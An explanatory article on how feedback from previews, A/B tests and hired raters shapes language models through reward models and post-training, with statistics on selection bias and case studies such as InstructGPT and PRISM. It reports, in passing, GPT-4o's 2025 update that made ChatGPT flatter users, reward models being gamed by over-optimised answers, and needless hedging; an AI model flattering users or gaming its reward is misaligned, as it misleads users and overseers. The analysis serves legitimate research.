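# How feedback from limited previews shapes language models, and what early testers' preferences can and cannot show

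## How feedback from a preview reaches a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting how a passage would continue, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people converse with one. The companies that build these models seldom release a new one to everyone at once. They often begin with a limited preview, in which only selected or waitlisted people can use the model before its general release, or with a staged rollout, in which they release it to successively larger groups. The early users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, write complaints, choose between pairs of answers, and leave logs of what they did. The company reads some of this feedback and counts the rest, then changes how the model behaves.

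Feedback from a preview can shape how a model answers people because the model learns this late in its training. The company first trains a base model on a very large body of text. The base model continues text well but has no settled way of answering people. Post-training then gives the model its tone and habits, such as refusing certain requests. A company can repeat or adjust post-training without building the base model again. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024.

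Between a tester's reaction and the next version, the company may misunderstand what its users want, or it may understand them but choose a method that cannot produce it.

### Who gets in early, and what they can tell the company

Invitation-only access is the narrowest form of preview. In 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of organisations that already had an account representative at the company. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* explains that outsiders could neither apply nor join a waitlist. The models were not available in ChatGPT, and participants gave their feedback to their representative. Customers who use a model through a programming interface or a coding tool notice whether it finishes the job, what it costs, and whether a safety filter blocks legitimate work, but they have little opportunity to see how it talks to someone who is lonely.

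With a waitlist, members of the public apply and the company decides how quickly to admit them. Microsoft used one in early 2023 for the chatbot in its Bing search engine. Because applicants choose to queue for unfinished software, they are probably more curious about it than people who first use it a year later. In an opt-in alpha, existing users volunteer to try an unfinished version, knowing that the company wants their opinion. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it planned to add such a phase before some launches.

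In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to an old or a new version and measures their behaviour. The users may not know that they are taking part. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Typically, 10% of traffic goes to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week. Because assignment is random, a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the model. Previews that recruit testers through invitations, waitlists or calls for volunteers don't provide this assurance. An A/B test still covers only the people who use the product that week and only the behaviour the company chooses to measure.

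The company may receive explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a written complaint or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a judgement the company infers from the user's behaviour, such as continuing the conversation, rephrasing the question, copying the answer or leaving. Nie and colleagues experimented with five signals: whether the user carried on within ten minutes, two approving emoji reactions, a thumbs-down and a written comment.

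Users can judge some qualities far better than others. They notice tone and length immediately. They also notice refusals, but they complain when the model refuses a harmless request and hardly ever when it answers a harmful one, so their complaints mostly push the model towards refusing less. Accuracy is harder to judge, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to, and they may well give a confident error a thumbs-up. Whether a reply helped with a task often becomes clear only later and outside the conversation, such as when the user runs the program or hears back from the tax office. Enjoyment is easy to measure because it shows up in the logs as longer conversations and return visits, but it is also easy to mistake for usefulness.

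### The routes from a complaint to a change

If testers complain that a model rambles and flatters them, the company can respond in several ways, the quickest of which don't change the model itself.

A developer can respond to feedback by limiting the product. A cap on conversation length, a filter on certain topics or the removal of a feature takes effect as soon as engineers deploy it. Limits work well against a fault that appears only under known conditions, such as very long conversations. But they don't change how the model would behave if those conditions returned, and a cap on length also takes long conversations away from people who were making good use of them.

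Almost as quickly, the company can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places before every conversation. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and reduced the harm before replacing the model. An instruction to answer briefly and skip the compliments can bring out a style the model is already capable of, but it cannot supply missing knowledge or skill, and models follow instructions imperfectly. Meta's characters have written instructions for how to behave. In chats where testers mildly provoked an early version, 26.6% of responses broke those instructions, as graded by an LLM judge (a language model used to grade another's responses). Six versions of further training brought the figure down to 5.8%, which suggests that rewording the instructions would not have fixed much of the problem.

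Training also produces checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different points in training, and the company can switch the model in service to another checkpoint. It can return to an earlier one, as OpenAI did when it began restoring the earlier GPT-4o that Monday, which took around 24 hours. A team can also pick the next release from a pool of candidates, as Meta's does, with the help of benchmarks and side-by-side comparisons. An older checkpoint's behaviour is already familiar, but restoring it to recover the old tone also brings back errors that the update had fixed. If a team ranks twenty nearly equal checkpoints on a few hundred ratings, much of the top checkpoint's lead is due to chance.

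The remaining routes retrain the model. This happens roughly once a month, judging by Meta, which deployed eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025.

In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. This suits faults where somebody can write the right response. For example, Meta's characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. Nie and colleagues collected failures from live traffic, trained on corrected examples and on pairs of better and worse replies, and cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test set. They also had to correct the automatic scorer they used in training, because it favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. A complaint describes only the symptom, so somebody has to work out the cause before writing examples. "Too long" may mean that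 the model repeats itself or that it answers a question nobody asked, and each fault needs different examples. Fine-tuning also works poorly when good behaviour depends on judgement across thousands of situations, because a few hundred examples will not cover them.

Companies use reinforcement learning to adjust a model's behaviour. The model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal (a score used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely) rates them, and training adjusts the model to match. This also affects requests for which nobody wrote an example answer and behaviour that nobody complained about, but it cannot correct a fault that none of the signals detects. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. By the company's own account, in April 2025 a new signal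 based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks helped to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

### How a choice between two answers becomes a score

Reinforcement learning consumes far more scores than people could ever supply by hand. Companies therefore collect preference data, records of which of two or more responses a person preferred, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the score that human judges would give to a response. OpenAI made the procedure widely known with InstructGPT in 2022. The usual formula is much older. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, for ranking things from paired comparisons:

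P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't affect it.

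Suppose 73 of 100 testers prefer answer A to answer B, and 60 of 100 prefer B to C. The first result corresponds to a score gap of about 1.0 between A and B (the natural logarithm of 73/27), and the second to a gap of about 0.4 between B and C. The gaps add up to 1.4, so the formula predicts that about 80% of testers would choose A over C, even though nobody compared the two.

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number as the score for an answer, including answers that weren't in its training data. During training, the penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. If the model scored the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31, and if it scored it 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

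The formula turns disagreement between people into a difference in quality, which matters a lot for previews. A gap of 1.0 may mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 73 people firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. Unless something in the conversation shows which kind of person is asking, the reward model gives the same scores in both cases, and training pushes everyone's answers towards A.

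Training can also cause reward overfitting, in which the reward model's score rises while real quality stays flat or falls. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, most of them between ordinary answers, and its scores are reliable only for similar answers. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring answers, and eventually it finds some that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. For example, it may favour longer answers because they happened to win most of the recorded comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training against a second reward model that imitated it. The gold score first rose with the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point, and then declined.

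How far is too far depends on how many comparisons stand behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling for the average gain in true quality over the starting model, in a simplified setting where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the distance that training may move the model (technically a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit, so a company with few comparisons gains nothing by training harder and risks overfitting. More data raise the ceiling slowly. With p at 1, going from a thousand comparisons to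 a million raises it by a factor of only about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. However, one large model had labelled all of them, so there was only one set of preferences to learn, and it was correct by construction. Preview testers may not share one set of preferences, and theirs may not be the right ones to learn.

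### When the preview crowd differs from the later crowd

Selection bias is error that arises when the people or responses observed differ systematically from those of interest. Suppose power users make up 80% of a preview but only 20% of the later user base. If 70% of power users and 30% of everyone else want terse answers, then 62% of preview users want them, compared with 38% of later users.

- In the preview: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% in favour.
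- Among later users: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% in favour.

The majority preference has reversed even though no individual has changed their mind. A reward model trained on the preview would put terse answers ahead by 0.49, the natural logarithm of 62/38, and one trained on the later users would put them behind by the same amount.

If the company recorded which testers were power users, it can correct the estimate by reweighting. Suppose the preview had 1,000 testers. The 800 power users should count as 200 people, so each gets a weight of 0.25, and the other 200 testers should count as 800, so each gets a weight of 4. The 560 power users who want terse answers then count as 140, and the 60 other testers who want them count as 240. That makes 380 out of 1,000, the correct 38%. But the estimate now depends mostly on 200 people, so its margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared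 with 3 for a random sample of 1,000.

Reweighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose the occasional users who joined the preview were mostly programmers, but most occasional users are not, and only 10% of all occasional users want terse answers. The true figure is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%. The reweighted preview still gives 38%, with a reasonable margin of error and nothing to indicate the mistake. Reweighting also cannot help with a group that is missing altogether, because zero testers multiplied by any weight is still zero.

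Real user bases differ in this way. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot during six months of 2024. Those who used it on more days wrote more complex messages, brought more professional tasks and completed more of what they attempted. Occasional users mostly did not grow into the habits of heavy users, so a preview full of enthusiasts does not simply show how other people will later use the model. Future heavy users already differed from the rest in their first conversations, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

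The user base as a whole nevertheless shifted towards the behaviour of heavy users, because newcomers differed from earlier adopters. This is the opposite of the drift in the invented example, so a company cannot assume it knows even the direction. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat, a large public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their data, over-represents power users. Other researchers have used it to train models and build tests.

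The makeup of ChatGPT's users changed within three years. Roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names in early 2023, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Among users whose names allowed a guess, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the share with typically feminine names at 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. The underlying study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), also describes early adopters as disproportionately male. These figures don't prove that men and women want different answers from a chatbot. Analysts can later detect this shift from users' names, but they usually have no similar record of users' patience, loneliness or trust in computers.

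### Who presses the button

Feedback from a preview can mislead even when the testers perfectly represent the later users, because most testers leave none. The probability that a given user leaves feedback after a given answer, called response propensity, tends to depend on what the user thought of the answer.

Let a share s of users be satisfied, and let satisfied users press a button r times as often as dissatisfied ones. If a dissatisfied user presses with probability a, a satisfied one presses with probability ra. The thumbs-up then amount to s × ra of all users and the thumbs-down to (1 - s) × a. The a cancels, and the share of feedback that is positive is

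sr/(sr + 1 - s)

If 80% of users are satisfied and r is one tenth, the formula gives 0.08/(0.08 + 0.2), or 29%. The error comes from satisfied and dissatisfied users responding at different rates, not from the low response rate overall, since with r at 1 the formula returns s however few people respond. Collecting ten times as many clicks at the same r would reduce the random error, but the estimate would still center on 29%.

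Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive while the estimated true quality was 83%. The estimate calls for some caution because it comes from an earlier filing of their own. By the formula, both figures can be right only if dissatisfied users responded about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones. That ratio is not absurd, but 34% would also fit a satisfied share of 61% if the ratio were three to one, and the clicks alone are not enough to determine which ratio is right.

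Sorting the clicks by topic does not solve this. Post-stratification, the reweighting used in the previous example, assumes that within each group the people who respond resemble those who do not. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this assumption on a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had graded for quality. They hid the grades and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. About 62% of the answers were good, but the estimate from the raw simulated feedback was 26%. Weighting by topic raised it only to 36%, because unhappy users were over-represented within nearly every topic. For each topic, the feedback gives only two numbers, how many people responded and how many of them were pleased, which is too few to determine three unknowns: the satisfied share, the response rate of pleased users, and the response rate of displeased users.

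The gap closed only when the researchers added an outside assumption, that dissatisfied users are a few times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones. Their estimate then reached 55%, with a range from 38% to 72%. This worked because the simulated users behaved roughly as assumed. In a run where satisfaction didn't affect whether users responded, the estimate made with the same assumption was off by 12.5 points, while the raw average was off by only 2.5. A company that wants to know r has to measure it separately, for instance by asking a random sample of silent users what they thought.

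Comparing two versions has the same problem. The better version gets a higher share of thumbs-up if r stays the same, but a new version can change r. Suppose each version satisfies 80% of users, but the new one's warmer manner makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, raising r from 0.1 to 0.2. The positive share of feedback rises from 29% to 44% with no gain in satisfaction. There is some evidence for this concern. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to give their thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.

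Implicit feedback, such as copying an answer, is also hard to interpret because people don't act on every answer they like. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that people copy an answer when they both like it and are inclined to act. They therefore count a copied answer as liked, but allow that an uncopied one may have been good or bad. People copy facts into documents, for example, but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as a failure will learn to score good conversation too low. In simulations on three public datasets, Wang and colleagues compared a model trained this way with one that also estimated each answer's chance of drawing a reaction. On one dataset, the first model accounted for 15% of the variation in the true ratings and the second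 for 52%. These researchers also generated the reactions themselves, so the size of the gain among real users is unknown.

### Faults that no tester met

Some faults are too rare for a preview to show. If a fault occurs in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance that n sessions in a row are clean is (1 - p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. For large n, the highest remaining value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. So after 3,000 sessions without a fault, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. In a product with ten million sessions a day, that rate would mean 10,000 faulty sessions daily. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the preview would need three million clean sessions.

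The bound assumes that the sessions are independent. Thirty testers with a hundred sessions each also make 3,000, but if the fault depends on the person (on a language, a delusion, or a habit of confiding in the model), the preview has sampled only thirty cases, and about one user in ten could still be prone to it. The bound also holds only for conversations like those the testers had. A company can ask testers to look for a suspected fault, which finds it sooner but no longer shows how often ordinary users would run into it.

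This assumes that testers recognise the fault and report it. Many people enjoy flattery, so they may not do either. If testers report only one instance in ten, 3,000 sessions without a complaint provide only as much evidence as 300 sessions with full reporting, and the fault could still occur in 1 in 100 sessions.

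## OpenAI's first API customers and the question of whose preferences count

OpenAI's InstructGPT, which made reward models widely known, grew out of a limited preview. From 2020, OpenAI let customers use GPT-3, a base model, through an API, which lets other people's software send text to a model and receive its reply. For most of the project, customers gained access through a waitlist. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often failed to do what people asked. When a prompt in French requested a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but OpenAI recorded who contributed to each part of its training, and later researchers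 have tested how much the choice of those people matters.

### Customers wrote the prompts, contractors judged the answers

Customers could try the models in the Playground, a web page where they typed a prompt and read the reply. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they typed. The researchers used only these prompts, not the text that customers' finished products sent to the models, because consent was easier to obtain in the Playground. The collection therefore shows what customers tried out, which may differ from what their own users later asked for.

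No customer could supply more than about 200 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues apply the limit to each user account in one passage and to each organisation in another, which would matter for a firm with many accounts. Either way, the limit kept a few busy customers from dominating the data, but it could not add prompts from people still on the waitlist. The training set for reinforcement learning held 31,144 prompts, an average of about six per customer, which implies roughly 5,200 customers.

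The contractors classified 46% of the customers' prompts as requests to write something, 12% as open questions, 11% as requests for ideas and 8% as chat. About 96% of the prompts were in English.

Training had three steps. For the first, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Only 1,430 of these prompts came from customers, who seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote the rest. They based some on the uses that people had described in their waitlist applications. In early 2021, OpenAI gave API customers a model trained this way, and their prompts to it became the main material for the other two steps.

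To train the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of which came from customers. The reward model learned from pairs of ranked answers, 36 for a ranking of nine, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts, and no human scored the answers. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its fine-tuned starting point, to reduce overfitting to the reward model. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model had become worse at translation and several reading tests.

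So the model was trained on customers' prompts, but contractors decided what counted as a good answer. The process did not record whether customers liked the replies.

The researchers tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to its training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

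The team also retrained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% with the T0 model. Ouyang and colleagues think one reason is that researchers build such collections around tasks with answers that are easy to score, like classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what API customers did, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the customers' prompts, because InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning and on answers written by contractors. Still, OpenAI could hardly have known what people wanted to do with the model without giving some of them access.

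### What a 73% agreement rate can mean

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It tested candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and on how well they replied to sensitive requests. Candidates also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt they could recognise sensitive speech. The pass mark for agreement was about 75%, so a careful candidate whose taste consistently differed from the researchers' was less likely to be hired.

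Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. The contractors worked from detailed written instructions, which may have affected the model. For example, InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this. The researchers suspect that contractors rewarded such answers partly because the instructions told them to reward humility about what one knows.

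Any two of these contractors agreed about 73% of the time on which answer was better. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Leaving ties aside, at least two very different situations would produce this figure:

- All contractors have the same taste, but each slips in 16% of comparisons. Two of them agree when both choose correctly or both slip, which happens in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases.
- Nobody ever slips, but 16% of contractors always want the opposite of what the others want. Two contractors picked at random then belong to the same camp with a probability of 0.84² + 0.16², which is again 73%.

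If contractors disagree only because some make mistakes, the majority answer suits everyone, and adding raters removes the errors. But if they fall into two groups with different preferences, the majority answer is wrong for about one person in six, and adding raters only makes the company more certain of that answer. OpenAI could not easily tell which was the case because, to save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons.

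Slips may account for some of the 27% disagreement among OpenAI's contractors. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on why raters disagree, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the contractors were as inconsistent, slips alone would explain nearly all of their disagreement, though the tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. The survey also reports that people have stable individual preferences. Disagreement about toxicity often reflects people's social perspective, but demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement about matters such as whether two words are similar.

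Two further checks by Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the contractors had similar tastes. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices they had learned from. But because the second group came from the same suppliers, its agreement is weak evidence of what people outside that pool, such as a pensioner in Lagos, would prefer.

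### The researchers' own account of whom they served

In a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues write that they adjusted the model to the preferences of their contractors, to their own preferences, since they wrote the contractors' instructions, and to what API customers found worth asking. They do not claim to have captured human values in general. They also point out that a customer's interests may conflict with those of the people who use the customer's product. For instance, a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

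"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that the preview's customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone such models affect. The waitlist had started with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards people they knew.

Contractors cannot fully correct for this, because they rank only answers to questions that somebody has asked. If no one on the waitlist asks how to write to an estranged brother, no contractor judges a reply to that request, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other kinds of writing. Contractors also had to guess from the prompt what a customer wanted, without seeing where the reply would appear.

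On the other hand, hiring judges does solve the problem of users who give no feedback. Contractors rated nearly everything OpenAI assigned to them, except prompts that made no sense to them. The drawback was that OpenAI relied on people who had no use for the answers.

Ouyang and colleagues considered it impossible to train one system that fits everyone's preferences at once. They suggested training models that users could adjust to the preferences of different groups, and giving more weight to raters from a minority when a text mainly affects that minority.

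### The users who came later

ChatGPT's user base soon changed after its launch in November 2022. Chatterji and colleagues found that the early male majority had disappeared by mid-2025 and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. They sorted a sample of conversations by topic automatically, so that no researcher had to read them. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages. Practical guidance and writing each accounted for about 28% of conversations, looking for information for 21%, and programming for only a small share.

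Users' purposes also changed quickly. Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* reports that 53% of messages were unrelated to work in June 2024 and 73% a year later, while total use grew fivefold. It also quotes the study's finding that users under 26 sent nearly half of all adults' messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that only 16% of messages from users aged 66 and over concerned work.

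In mid-2024, almost half of ChatGPT use was for work. A year later the share was about a quarter, so a company that had tuned ChatGPT to its mid-2024 users would have tuned it to a group that used it more for work than later users did. The study covers only consumer accounts, so it cannot show how API customers changed. It also measures what people asked about, not whether the newcomers liked different answers. To find that out, researchers have to let different people judge the same models.

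### When different people judge the same models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. The UK and US samples, of at least 300 people each, roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies so that the regions with the most active crowdworkers would not dominate the sample.

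Each participant held six conversations. They wrote the opening prompt for each, received answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated the answers on a slider from terrible to perfect. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to touch on the participant's values, and two had to concern a controversial topic. The data therefore contain more disagreement than ordinary use would.

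The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr did well on controversial topics and poorly in free conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

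Some of this movement is surely chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 people, support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. At most about 900 participants came from outside the UK and US, so the regional panels cannot have been large. But differences in what people talked about don't explain everything. People who entered nearly identical prompts still disagreed about which answers were good. One such prompt was "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

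An experiment with the same data most closely resembles a company's preview. Kirk and colleagues drew a panel at random, let it choose the model it rated highest on average, and then calculated how well that model suited a whole population. They repeated this many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative samples, and with panels of 100 people who were all male, all white or all at least 45. In the US data, smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model, and all-male panels chose worse for the population than mixed panels did. All-white panels tended to choose models that suited the US population as a whole better than the choices of mixed panels of the same size, so a company that looked only at the average would have preferred an all-white panel. But those models suited non-white participants worse.

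The model that US participants chose most often was their favourite in 45% of the comparisons that included it. This is well above the 25% expected by chance with four answers on the screen, but participants still preferred another model in most cases. With all 21 models on offer, the share could only be lower.

A larger study points to age as the main dividing line. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, report on 23,404 participants in the US and UK. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns they picked a winner overall and on four separate qualities. The researchers sampled by age, ethnicity and political affiliation and estimated the advantage of model i over model j, for a given rater, as

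advantage = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j)/√3

Here θ is a model's general score, and u is the sum of three adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps their sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. An extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties then converts the advantage into the chances of a win, a tie and a loss. To rank the models for a whole country, the researchers averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its census share.

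The national ranking can hide differences between groups. If a model's adjustment is +0.3 among the young and −0.3 among the old, and the groups are equally large, the adjustments cancel and the national score describes neither group. The formula also adds the adjustments together, so a preference found only among, say, older Black Republicans would be absorbed into the separate figures for age, ethnicity and party.

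Petrova and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. Below it, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Rank differences are a crude measure, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could swap places on very little evidence. The age pattern is more convincing because it appeared in both the United States and Britain, which one would not expect if it were due to luck. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

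### Varied raters cannot choose an answer that nobody shows them

Recruiting a more varied panel helps only if the replies its members compare differ in ways they disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers two secular replies, both groups have to choose between those, and their choices won't reveal that they wanted different things.

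To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of the researchers' 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose among an ordinary answer from a Llama model and three answers the researchers had prepared. Most sets of prepared answers varied along one of two scales from research on values around the world. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from a concern with physical and economic security to a concern with self-expression. Two of the answers took opposite ends of a scale and the third took the middle.

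Every country contained people on all sides, but the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same prompts responded much alike. In English, their answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner, which held only 41% of the participants. That percentage is inexact because part of the spread among people is noise. If the prompts were split equally among the scales, each participant answered about seven per scale, and someone who picked prepared answers at random would typically land about 0.15 from the midpoint of a 0-to-1 scale.

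The sameness of the answers doesn't depend on that calculation. The researchers asked each model for four answers to a prompt, the most that raters usually see. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards security. When they instead asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

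The researchers then tested what a model can learn from ordinary and deliberately varied sets of answers. They took prompts from PRISM and had an LLM judge act as a rater who always preferred one end of a scale. When the judge chose among four ordinary answers, the fine-tuned models learned almost nothing of this preference and beat the original model about half the time, as expected by chance. When the answers were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. Ordinary answers from 21 different models worked far worse than varied answers from a single model. The judge was more consistent than people are, and it also graded the results, so the figures don't predict results with real raters. But a method that fails with a rater who has one fixed preference is unlikely to succeed with a group whose preferences differ.

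The researchers used varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. With such data, researchers can see both how people differ on one prompt and how one person chooses across many. This can help them distinguish lasting differences between groups from individual mistakes, which they could not do with OpenAI's data.

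In most previews, testers choose between drafts that one company's models wrote. If the drafts are alike, even a representative group of testers will appear to agree. Written complaints help because a tester can ask for something that neither draft contains.

### How far a hired panel can fill the gaps

A company might reply that these problems are manageable, because people mostly want the same things and a hired panel can stand in for anyone the preview missed. There is considerable support for this. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five measures. Panels are also inexpensive. That study collected about 24,000 comparisons, and at £9 an hour and roughly 15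 minutes per comparison, the raters' pay comes to about £54,000, which is very little for a company that trains such models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the raters and sells this service, but that does not affect the calculation.

Agreement is weaker on other qualities. When PRISM participants rated how important it was that a model reflect their own values, the ratings averaged 54 and ranged widely. A panel's ratings can show that everyone wants correct answers without showing how a model should talk about religion or how warmly it should reply to someone who is upset.

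Quotas don't settle such questions either, because people within a group disagree. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate how culturally appropriate models' answers were, from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 answers with the most disagreement received both a 1 and a 5. Because these answers were selected for disagreement, they can't be used to estimate how common such splits are, but they do show that a quota for Arabic speakers would not yield a single Arabic opinion. Training the raters may not produce agreement either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites earlier work in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, although both groups had been trained.

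Current language models agree with some groups of people less than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with human raters of offensive content. On three collections of ratings, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On a fourth collection, the groups they agreed with most varied by model. A company could use findings like these to decide whom to recruit first for a preview, since reweighting feedback cannot replace people who were left out.

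Hired panels also ask different questions from real users. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, 71.5% of conversations were searches for information and 2.4% were requests for technical help. In ChatGPT, information-seeking made up 21% of conversations, though the two studies sorted conversations differently. People who have 15 minutes to fill and no problem to solve will probably ask about health, sport or cooking, as many of these participants did. Such conversations seldom test a model's trustworthiness. Participants chose a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall.

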